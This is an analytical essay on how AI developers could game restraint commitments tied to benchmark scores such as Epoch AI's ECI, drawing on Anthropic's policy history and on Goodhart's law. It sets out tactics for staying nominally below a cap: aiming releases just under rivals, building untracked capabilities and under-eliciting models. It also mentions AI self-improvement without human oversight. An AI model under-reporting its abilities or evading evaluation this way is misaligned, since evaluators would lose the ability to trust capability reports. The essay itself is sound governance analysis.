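# How AI developers could game restraint commitments tied to benchmark leads

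## What it means to tie restraint to a benchmark lead

A restraint commitment is an AI developer's promise not to train, use or release a model under stated conditions. The condition can be a benchmark lead, in which case the developer agrees to hold back any model that would outscore every rival's best model on a published test. This rule looks easy to check because anyone can compare two scores, but it also gives the developer a reason to influence them. How far it can do so depends on what the test measures and on the exact wording of the promise.

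The promise concerns the frontier, the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached at a given time. Developers also use internal models that they have not released, so the frontier across all models may be higher than the frontier that outsiders can test. A frontier developer is a company whose best models are at or near the frontier, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

The case for holding back starts from a worry about speed, which some people inside AI companies share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next generation. Nobody has a dependable way to make sure that a model's aims match what its makers intended (the problem of alignment), so Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing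 the frontier* (2026) that developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", a process in which each generation of AI builds a stronger one.

If a safety-minded company releases the best model in the world, the argument goes, rivals learn what is possible, their investors ask why they are behind, and they speed up. The company would therefore do more good a step behind the leader, where it can still study and sell strong models without setting the pace. This depends on whether rivals would go slower with nobody to chase. If they would not, the careful company gives up revenue and influence while other companies advance the frontier anyway. Anyone who accepts the argument still has to define "a step behind", and a benchmark seems to offer a way to do that.

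### What benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for instance, consists of questions on subjects from genetics to international law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes its history. When MMLU appeared in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, against 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Then companies stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and the gaps between leading models had become too small to distinguish from noise. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three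 years.

Saturation makes it hard to tell which developer is ahead. Two models that both score 91% on MMLU may differ a great deal in ability, but under a rule tied to MMLU neither would be ahead. Very hard benchmarks have the same problem with weak models, which all score near zero.

METR, a Berkeley group that tests AI models, tried another unit, the time a human needs for the longest programming tasks a model can complete. This measure also reached its limits. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, and Lee reports that the confidence interval on its result ran from 5 to 66 hours. By November, METR was warning that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

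### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A composite index combines scores from many benchmarks into one. Epoch AI publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it. The paper's dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. Plain averages don't work with so many gaps, because a model tested only on hard benchmarks would look worse than one tested only on easy benchmarks.

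Their way round this comes from item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Each model gets one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The score rises towards 100% as capability increases and falls towards zero as it decreases, and the slope sets how fast. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of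 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

The index handles missing scores by running the same formula backwards to estimate a model's capability from the scores it does have. If a new model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and nobody has tried it on WeirdML, the ARC-AGI score implies a capability of about 150, which in turn implies a score of about 59% on WeirdML. An estimate from a single benchmark would be fragile, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where benchmarks best distinguish between models. A program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match every known score. It assigns a high difficulty to a benchmark if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it.

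*C* and *D* enter the formula only through their difference, so the scale needs fixed reference points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model with an ECI of 155 is therefore above GPT-5 by a quarter of the gap between those two models. An ECI score has meaning only through such comparisons.

The score that puts a model in the lead can be quite uncertain. In a December 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with an estimated score of 153.99 and an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. Epoch AI has since estimated that the public frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so that interval of nearly seven points is equivalent to about six months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at 152.03, fell just inside the lower end of the interval.

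The scores also change retroactively, because every new result feeds into the joint fit. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had fallen to 153.06 and GPT-5.2 had risen to 153.31, which reversed their order. Some of that change may have arisen because the December analysis included older models that the regular index leaves out. But Epoch AI cautions that a model's score may shift slightly even when its own data have not changed.

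Ho and colleagues also concede that no single number captures everything a model can do. In their data, several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Capability is *tracked* if the chosen metric records it and *untracked* if the metric misses it.

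The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes another composite, the Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Anthropic also computes its own version of the ECI, usually called AECI. According to the reference entry *Epoch AI*, AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, but relies mainly on Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Few results link the internal and public data, so a score on one version does not translate directly into a score on the other.

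### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and loss

A different kind of metric comes from inside the training process. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls this training a compressor in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), because the better one can predict text, the less space it takes to store. He regards pretraining as the source of the intelligence that later methods harness. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and training rewards the outputs that score well. Kaplan credits RL with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

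Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that developers kept out of its training. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the penalty for that token is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. The loss is the average penalty over the whole text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it expresses the same quantity on a different scale. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.7, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. As Kaplan points out, RL does not affect this measurement, because developers take it on the raw pretrained model.

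**Lower loss means a better model, so a cap on capability is a minimum on loss.** overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives GPT-3.5 a loss (log-perplexity) of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, with later models below 0.8. A limit of 0.70 would permit a model at 0.76 and forbid one at 0.68.

Loss also depends on the text used for measurement and on how a developer splits it into tokens. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed held-out dataset from its own codebase, so those models can be compared with one another. Comparison between companies is harder. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Comparing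 perplexity per token without adjusting for this would put Anthropic closer to any fixed limit than it really was.

### The five choices in a commitment

The drafters of any commitment of this kind make five choices, whether or not they notice: the metric, the reference point, the models covered, what happens at the limit, and the adjudicator, who decides whether the developer has kept its word. The sample below shows all five in one sentence.

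> We will not release a model until another developer has released one with an ECI at least as high, according to Epoch AI's published scores.

Anthropic made no such promise, but its mid-2026 releases show what the promise would have forbidden. The figures are from Epoch AI as of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 |
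| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 24 July 2026 | 161.59 | 158.91–164.69 |

Anthropic would have had to hold back Fable 5, which beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77 points, but could have released Opus 5, which scored 0.12 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. Fable 5 would still have been unreleased on 1 September, since no other developer's released model had reached 162.48. It would have been the only Anthropic model held back in two years. Of the 13 models that set a new ECI record from September 2024 on, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and only Fable 5 from Anthropic.

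**The metric.** Epoch AI also computes indices for particular fields, such as mathematics, and gives the example of a model that performs at 160 on mathematics benchmarks and at 155 overall. If the best rival stood at 158 on both scales, the sample sentence would allow that model's release, but a version that used the mathematics index would not. Switching to another general index can matter as much. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's newly released GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index, so a promise not to take the lead on that index would have left OpenAI free to release the model. If a promise used AECI, outsiders could not recompute the scores, because they lack most of the benchmarks.

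**The reference point.** The sample commitment sets a relative cap, which limits a developer to the best score of any other developer and moves with that score. An absolute cap is fixed. Under an absolute cap of 160, Anthropic could not have released Fable 5, Opus 5 or anything stronger until someone revised the number. The relative cap is much looser over time. Anthropic's would have been 153.06 after Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 and 161.71 five months later. A relative cap restricts who can take the lead, but it doesn't limit how high scores can eventually go unless every developer signs. In that case nobody may pass the current best score, so the public frontier stops advancing. A single developer outside the agreement could restart it and raise the limit for all the others.

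However, which models an absolute cap on ECI allows can change as scores are revised. A cap at 153.5 would have ruled out Gemini 3 Pro on the December 2025 figures but allowed it on the September 2026 figures. Epoch AI also says that it may revisit the two anchors as new models and benchmarks come in. Anyone who writes an absolute cap on a scale like this therefore has to specify a fixed version of the scale as well as the number.

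**The models covered.** The sample sentence would have let Anthropic train Fable 5, keep it as an internal model and use it to help build a successor. That is a large gap for anyone worried about AI that builds AI. Covering internal models would close it on paper, but outsiders can't test models they have no access to. The article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that nobody could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The question of coverage also applies to rivals' models. If their internal models count towards the best score, the cap rises to a level that the developer making the commitment cannot see.

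The term "model" also needs defining. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before launch, the system handed about 8% of the Intelligence Index tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safeguards had flagged them. Including those tasks in the score describes the product that customers get, while excluding them gives a score closer to what Fable 5 itself can do.

When a developer reaches the limit, the sample promise only delays a release. A stricter promise would forbid training the model in the first place, but the ECI is poorly suited to that because a model can't be benchmarked until it exists. Loss is more suitable because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Kaplan says, which gives a developer some warning before it pays for the training run. A promise also needs a condition for lifting the limit. In the sample, a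 rival's progress is enough, and nobody has to show that anything has become safer. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for "common limits" would instead hold developers at a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached an agreed milestone.

**The adjudicator** must first settle how the rule treats the intervals, because in this case that choice affects the outcome more than the 0.77 points do. On point estimates, Fable 5 breaks the rule and Opus 5 keeps it. If a breach requires the whole interval to lie above the rival's score, Fable 5 also complies, since its interval starts at 159.33, below that score. If the developer must instead show that the whole interval lies below the rival's score, even Opus 5 fails, since its interval reaches 164.69. Strictly, the adjudicator would want an interval for the *gap* between two models, because an error in the difficulty of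 a shared benchmark moves both scores together.

A developer can judge for itself whether it holds the lead, leave that judgment to the publisher of an index, or let in an outside evaluator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent trial of outside evaluation. METR had a high level of access, but Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could state its overall conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, so readers got the conclusions without most of the evidence for them. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This access would let an adjudicator check internal models, though the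 public would still depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

A developer that signs something like the sample sentence, and wants to keep its word while losing as little as possible, has an incentive to game the commitment in four ways. It can aim each release just below a rival's score. It can work on capabilities the index doesn't track, so that its models improve but the index barely moves. It can under-report, publishing less evidence of capability than it has or could easily obtain, for instance by skimping on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. It can also try to influence which benchmarks count, so that the index gives little weight to what its models do best.

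## The promises made so far and why a score seemed to help

Two examples from Anthropic's history resemble that sample promise. The older is an informal understanding that some people say they got from the company's chief executive in private. The newer is a set of clauses in its written safety policy. Neither includes a score, and people have had trouble applying them, which is the best reason for wanting one.

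### "Not meaningfully advance the frontier"

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, talked to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and came away believing that the company had a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern then described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, almost a year before Anthropic published its first safety policy. As Gwern understood the plan, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but sell access only to second-best ones. It would wait for another company to move first and then catch up. Claude 2 seemed to fit this plan, because it was still well behind GPT-4.

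Gwern understood the promise to cover only releases, so Anthropic could have kept an internal model far ahead of everyone else's. In a leaked pitch deck, Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Some critics thought Amodei must have misled either the investors or the people worried about a race. Gwern saw no contradiction, since a company can train the best model without selling it. Others doubted that anyone would invest billions of dollars knowing the product would always be second-best.

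Anthropic staff remembered things differently. One researcher, who had looked into the company's strategy before joining, never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. The researcher recalled people there talking about thinking carefully before each release and about advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. The researcher described these as general thoughts about strategy, not commitments, and attributed the rest to an honest miscommunication that grew as people repeated it. A critic answered that another Anthropic employee had confirmed that the impression was widespread in 2022. The researcher replied that the critic had misdescribed what the employee said.

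Nobody produced a written promise, and even one of the harsher critics conceded that, as far as they knew, Anthropic had never made one in public. The evidence for the understanding is therefore what a few people remember of their conversations with Amodei. Their accounts agree on the gist, so they are hard to dismiss, but an investor's memory of a conversation is a poor basis for working out what a company may release.

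### Did Claude 3 Opus break the promise?

The argument became heated in March 2024, when Anthropic released its Claude 3 Opus model. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that the Claude 3 family "sets new industry benchmarks" and that Opus outperformed its peers on most of the common tests, "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Anyone who believed in the earlier understanding could read this as an announcement that Anthropic had broken it.

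Whether Opus was ahead depended on which version of GPT-4 it was compared with. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that Opus's self-reported scores "consistently beat GPT-4", something no other model had managed in the year since GPT-4 came out. Understanding AI's *Claude 3*, a newsletter's review of the launch, reported that Opus narrowly beat GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newer version, on MMLU, with 86.8% against 86.4%. But 86.4% was the original GPT-4's score from 2023, and readers who checked Anthropic's table found that it mostly used the original. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo after working on the prompts. When readers collected those scores, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo was ahead of Opus on every benchmark where both had scores.

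This comparison wasn't quite fair either. At least one of OpenAI's results, on MMLU, used an elaborate prompting method that Anthropic had presumably not used for Opus, so the difference in prompting may explain some of the gap. One independent tester ran both models on 267 Connections puzzles from the *New York Times*, in which the player sorts words into groups. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus scored 27.3. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers without knowing which model wrote which, voters preferred Opus to the early versions of GPT-4 but not to GPT-4 Turbo. Opus was most likely to be ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which it did very well, but nobody had GPQA results for the newer GPT-4 models. Several people who tried Opus on their own work thought it slightly better than any model OpenAI was selling.

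Defenders concluded that Anthropic had roughly matched its rival a year late, as one would expect of a company that stays behind. One added that OpenAI would no doubt soon release something much stronger, in effect comparing Anthropic with a model that nobody outside OpenAI had seen. A critic replied that Anthropic was in the wrong either way. If Opus did not beat its peers, the launch post was misleading, and if it did, Anthropic had let people believe something false about its plans. Over the following weeks, another critic came closer to thinking that Opus had meaningfully advanced the frontier.

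Both sides had the same numbers but couldn't settle the matter because neither "meaningfully" nor "frontier" had a measure. Suppose Amodei had instead promised in 2022 never to release a model that scored more than two points above the best rival on MMLU. Opus led the original GPT-4 by 0.4 points, and counting GPT-4 Turbo could only have shrunk that lead, so Anthropic would have kept its promise and could easily have proved it. It might have broken a similar promise tied to GPQA. In either case, Moskovitz would have known in advance what the promise meant, and the argument would have been about whether Anthropic had picked a sensible test.

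Anthropic issued no clarification at the time, and people were still asking for one after it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet later that year. Amodei has since described the dilemma. His theory is that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices because recruits and customers favour them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also concedes in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which leaves some room for a promise to stay second, though he doesn't make one.

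### The competitor clauses in Anthropic's written policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with a limit that did not depend on who was ahead. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the policy matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. One drawback, according to GovAI, was that this design gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

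Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. The company blamed a collective action problem, in which each party does worse by acting responsibly alone. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. An Anthropic executive told *TIME*, in a remark repeated by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded that it had dropped the pledge before this situation had arisen.

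The pledge's replacement depends on what competitors do. The current text is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic still listed as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. An appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" covers three situations.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
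| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed to get one, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, now or soon, can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
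| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A lead obliges Anthropic to delay only if both halves of the first condition hold and Anthropic also lacks a strong safety argument. Releasing the world's highest-scoring model would not be enough. Fable 5 took first place on Epoch AI's index in June, but that alone doesn't make a model "highly capable" in this sense, and a narrow lead over a rival's public model is hardly clear evidence that the rival is far from building something similar.

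The first two rows also leave a gap. Suppose that Anthropic and one competitor both have highly capable models and the competitor is careless. Anthropic isn't in the lead, because the competitor also has a highly capable model, and the second row doesn't apply, because not every competitor has strong safety measures. Nothing in the appendix then requires a delay, although Anthropic gave exactly this case as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but this is a non-binding intention.

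The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the new policy has no gate before deployment and that Anthropic commits to safety only when in the lead, "unless they change their minds again". The first complaint is mostly right. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, but outside the competitor clauses no result of that analysis automatically stops a release. The second is too strong, because the second row can also force a delay. His worry about changes of mind has some basis, because Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. The older policy could also be changed. An employee who defended the rewrite in a personal post pointed out that the company had always kept the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt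 similar ones.

### Who decides that Anthropic is ahead

The first step is to establish whether a model is highly capable, which Anthropic ties to the automation of AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" also meets it, which Anthropic defines as an observed or expected doubling in the rate of progress that it can plausibly attribute largely to AI doing research.

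A doubling here means a year that brings as much progress as two ordinary years. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain, so a year at double speed would bring about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The faster rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models without such help. The trend must also seem likely to bring still more acceleration if it continues.

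The number in this half of the condition measures how fast AI is improving. Anthropic gives no benchmark, index or margin for its lead. It needs "clear evidence" about what competitors will soon develop, and it stops being bound when it no longer believes that its lead is "significant", a word that, like "meaningfully" in 2022, describes the required lead without quantifying it. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its best judgment.

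Anthropic makes that judgment, and a model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it is. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decides how to interpret the text and, with the chief executive, makes the final decisions on risk assessments and the resulting deployment plans. If a decision to proceed rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to oversee it, must also approve. Anthropic must commission an outside review of any risk report that covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. The reviewer may publish disagreements, but no outsider can rule that Anthropic has a lead and must wait.

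The definition of "highly capable" became a practical matter in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. In the 10 November version, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated one day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic count an acceleration that it only expects.

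In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewer METR had already judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the unredacted report that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

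Meeting the threshold does not by itself mean that Anthropic must now wait. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind or when it expected them, so it is unclear whether a highly capable model is "imminent". The second half of the condition, the lead clause, still requires clear evidence that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and all other developers are not close behind. Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, which leaves open whether it thinks the lead clause applies.

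### An incentive to look second

Under the 2022 understanding, Anthropic would have broken its word by releasing a model that was meaningfully ahead, however safe it was, whereas the 2026 clause lets it lead by any margin if it can make a strong safety argument. Under either one, a company that wants to avoid delays benefits from appearing not to be ahead. In 2024 the best defence of releasing Opus was that GPT-4 Turbo was better, and in 2026 the easiest way out of a delay would be to believe that a rival is about to catch up.

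The required standard of evidence makes this easier. The lead clause applies only if Anthropic has *clear* evidence that nobody else will soon develop such a model, so when in doubt it may proceed. A company always knows more about its own unreleased models than about its rivals', so it will usually be in doubt. It can remain so without lying, by not looking too hard or by giving full weight to rumours about a competitor's next model. Even an honest executive may find those rumours more convincing when the alternative is to halt a training run. None of this is evidence that Anthropic has behaved this way, and its disclosure in November weakens the suspicion somewhat, though it came in a prospectus, where leaving out material facts can bring legal liability. That disclosure did not commit it to a pause, whereas under the older policy it would have had to stop unless the required safeguards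 were ready, which is the reason for silence that GovAI identified.

Commercial pressure works against restraint, because customers and investors want the best model. During the Claude 3 dispute, one commenter was inclined to treat launch posts as exaggeration rather than the company's real view. Another replied that if a company's own public statements don't count as evidence, nobody can hold it to anything. A vague promise lets a developer tell customers that it leads the frontier while telling worried observers that it hasn't meaningfully advanced the frontier.

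### The argument for a score

A published score would make that double message harder to sustain. If the promise refers to Epoch AI's index, the score a developer quotes to customers is also the one used to judge whether it has kept the promise. The developer could still advertise a different test on which it does better, but it could not give two accounts of its position on the index. If it advertised a record score there, it would be disclosing that it had broken the promise.

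A score would also make clear to both parties what they had agreed to. Moskovitz and the Anthropic researcher could both be honest about what they remember, because the phrase at issue can be read in more than one way. "No more than two points above the best released rival" leaves far less room for interpretation. A written threshold would protect the developer as well as the public. Anthropic spent months under suspicion over a model that, on most of the available tests, did not beat GPT-4 Turbo, and it could have ended the argument on launch day with a written threshold. A threshold would also hold up better when staff or attitudes change. Anthropic could still revise the number, but everyone would see it move from two to five, whereas people inside a company can come to read "meaningfully" more loosely without anyone noticing.

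A score is also easier to check. Outsiders cannot inspect what Amodei said in 2022 or what Anthropic believes about OpenAI's plans, but anyone with access to two released models can run the same test on both, as the person with the Connections puzzles did within days of the Claude 3 launch. Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and it is much easier to report that a model is three points over a limit than that a lead has become "significant". The dispute over the factor of 1.97 shows that a number is useful even when the evidence is mostly secret. METR could work through Anthropic's figures and find out how close they came to the threshold, which it could not have done with an unquantified phrase such as "dramatic acceleration".

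The most important advantage of a score is that it lets developers be compared, which bears on Anthropic's own reason for abandoning the pause. If restraint fails when one company attempts it alone, the remedy is for several to promise it together, with each holding back as long as the others do. Each then needs to see whether the others are complying. Anthropic's competitor clauses are already conditional in this way, but they depend on "strong evidence" about rivals that Anthropic expects often to lack, so they may seldom take effect. If every developer's models were scored on one scale, each company could check the condition without access to anyone's secrets, at least for released models. Supporters of a shared limit on pretraining loss, which OpenAI proposed in November 2026, can make the same argument. The wording of these promises also matters because they may shape legislation. GovAI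 notes that company policies of this type have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so vague wording in a voluntary promise may later be carried into a statute.

Anthropic has made a serious argument against relying on numbers. When it revised its policy in October 2024, it stopped relying on evaluations chosen in advance. It said that predefined tests may miss new risks or be more cautious than the danger warrants, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also removed some specific figures, including a rule on how much computing power to use for elicitation, because it had found that such methods go out of date. It had similar trouble with its research threshold, which in February 2026 was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. By July, Anthropic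 had rewritten this test twice and said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

These are good objections to using a benchmark to decide whether a model is *dangerous*. A test for that purpose must correspond to some real harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and a mistake in either direction is harmful. A test of who is ahead only has to rank models in roughly the right order, which it can do without anyone knowing the score at which models become dangerous. So a score suits a promise about leads better than it suits the thresholds from which Anthropic removed its numbers.

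No developer appears to have adopted a restraint rule based solely on a benchmark lead. Nobody has shown that the understanding Moskovitz described was a binding commitment, and it included no benchmark. Anthropic's lead clause is in force, but the company can satisfy it with a safety argument, however large its lead.

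## Goodhart's law when the metric is a ceiling

The case for using a score depends on the score meaning the same thing after a developer has promised to stay below it. Economists and social scientists have long doubted such assumptions, usually under the name of Goodhart's law.

### A remark about monetary targets

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so many set targets for money supply growth. Each country picked the measure of money that seemed to have the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, who was then an adviser at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that countries had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend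 to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..."

Goodhart meant his law as a "throwaway line" and admits he based it on only limited observations. Later work gave it some support. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* describes a 1985 comparison of developed economies, which found that in each country the targeted measure of money had a different relationship to the wider economy than the untargeted measures did.

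The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics. In a 1970s paper, later reprinted, Campbell (2011) wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He trusted Chicago's census figures more than its vote counts, although officials guarded the votes far more carefully. Votes had always decided who got jobs and money, whereas nobody had used the census for political decisions until recently.

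The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is easier to remember than Goodhart's sentence but less useful here. Restraint commitments rely on the regularity that models with higher scores tend to be more capable in the ways that worry people. Researchers observed this regularity while developers were trying to score as high as they could, so it is weak evidence about models whose developers have a reason to score low.

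### The corset, a ceiling on bank deposits

Britain also imposed a ceiling three times between 1973 and 1980, through a scheme nicknamed the corset that penalised any bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate. In the third round, deposits could grow by 4% up to the autumn of 1978 and by 1% a month after that. A bank that exceeded the limit had to place an interest-free deposit at the Bank of England, starting at 5% of the excess and rising to 50%.

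The Bank of England's 1982 review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, describes how banks and their customers got round the corset. Normally a bank took a deposit and lent the money to a company. Under the corset, it could guarantee the company's IOU, known as a bank bill. An investor who might otherwise have held a deposit then bought the bill. The company still borrowed the money, and the investor held something almost as safe and easy to sell as a certificate of deposit, but the transaction did not add to the deposits that the corset measured. Bills held outside the banks rose from £150 million in early 1978, before the third round, to nearly £2,700 million in the second quarter of 1980. They fell below £500 million after the corset ended.

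Some banks may also have moved loans elsewhere for the monthly reporting day. Before the second and third rounds, which markets widely expected, banks appear to have built up deposits so that their permitted growth would start from a higher base. An AI developer that expected a cap at the current best score would have a similar reason to raise that score before the cap was set.

The Bank of England nevertheless judged that the corset had largely contained the growth of the large deposits it targeted. It also thought that a temporary ceiling could have a real effect, because people need time and money to set up substitutes. But it doubted that anyone could define money to exclude close substitutes. Counting the bills would probably have encouraged other forms of lending that were harder to measure.

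### Four ways for a metric to fail

Goodhart's remark does not explain how a metric fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The answer-length example below comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies what happens when training optimizes too hard for an imperfect score.

| Variant | How the metric fails | Example from AI |
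| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Choosing by score also selects for luck | The best of fifty similar models does worse when researchers test it again |
| Extremal | Extreme scores lie where the old relationship no longer holds | Above about 93% on MMLU, a model gains points mainly by matching errors in the answer key |
| Causal | Someone changes the score by a route that bypasses ability | Good answers tend to be long, so training favours length, and answers get longer without getting better |
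| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims exploits the metric | A developer trains its model on the test questions |

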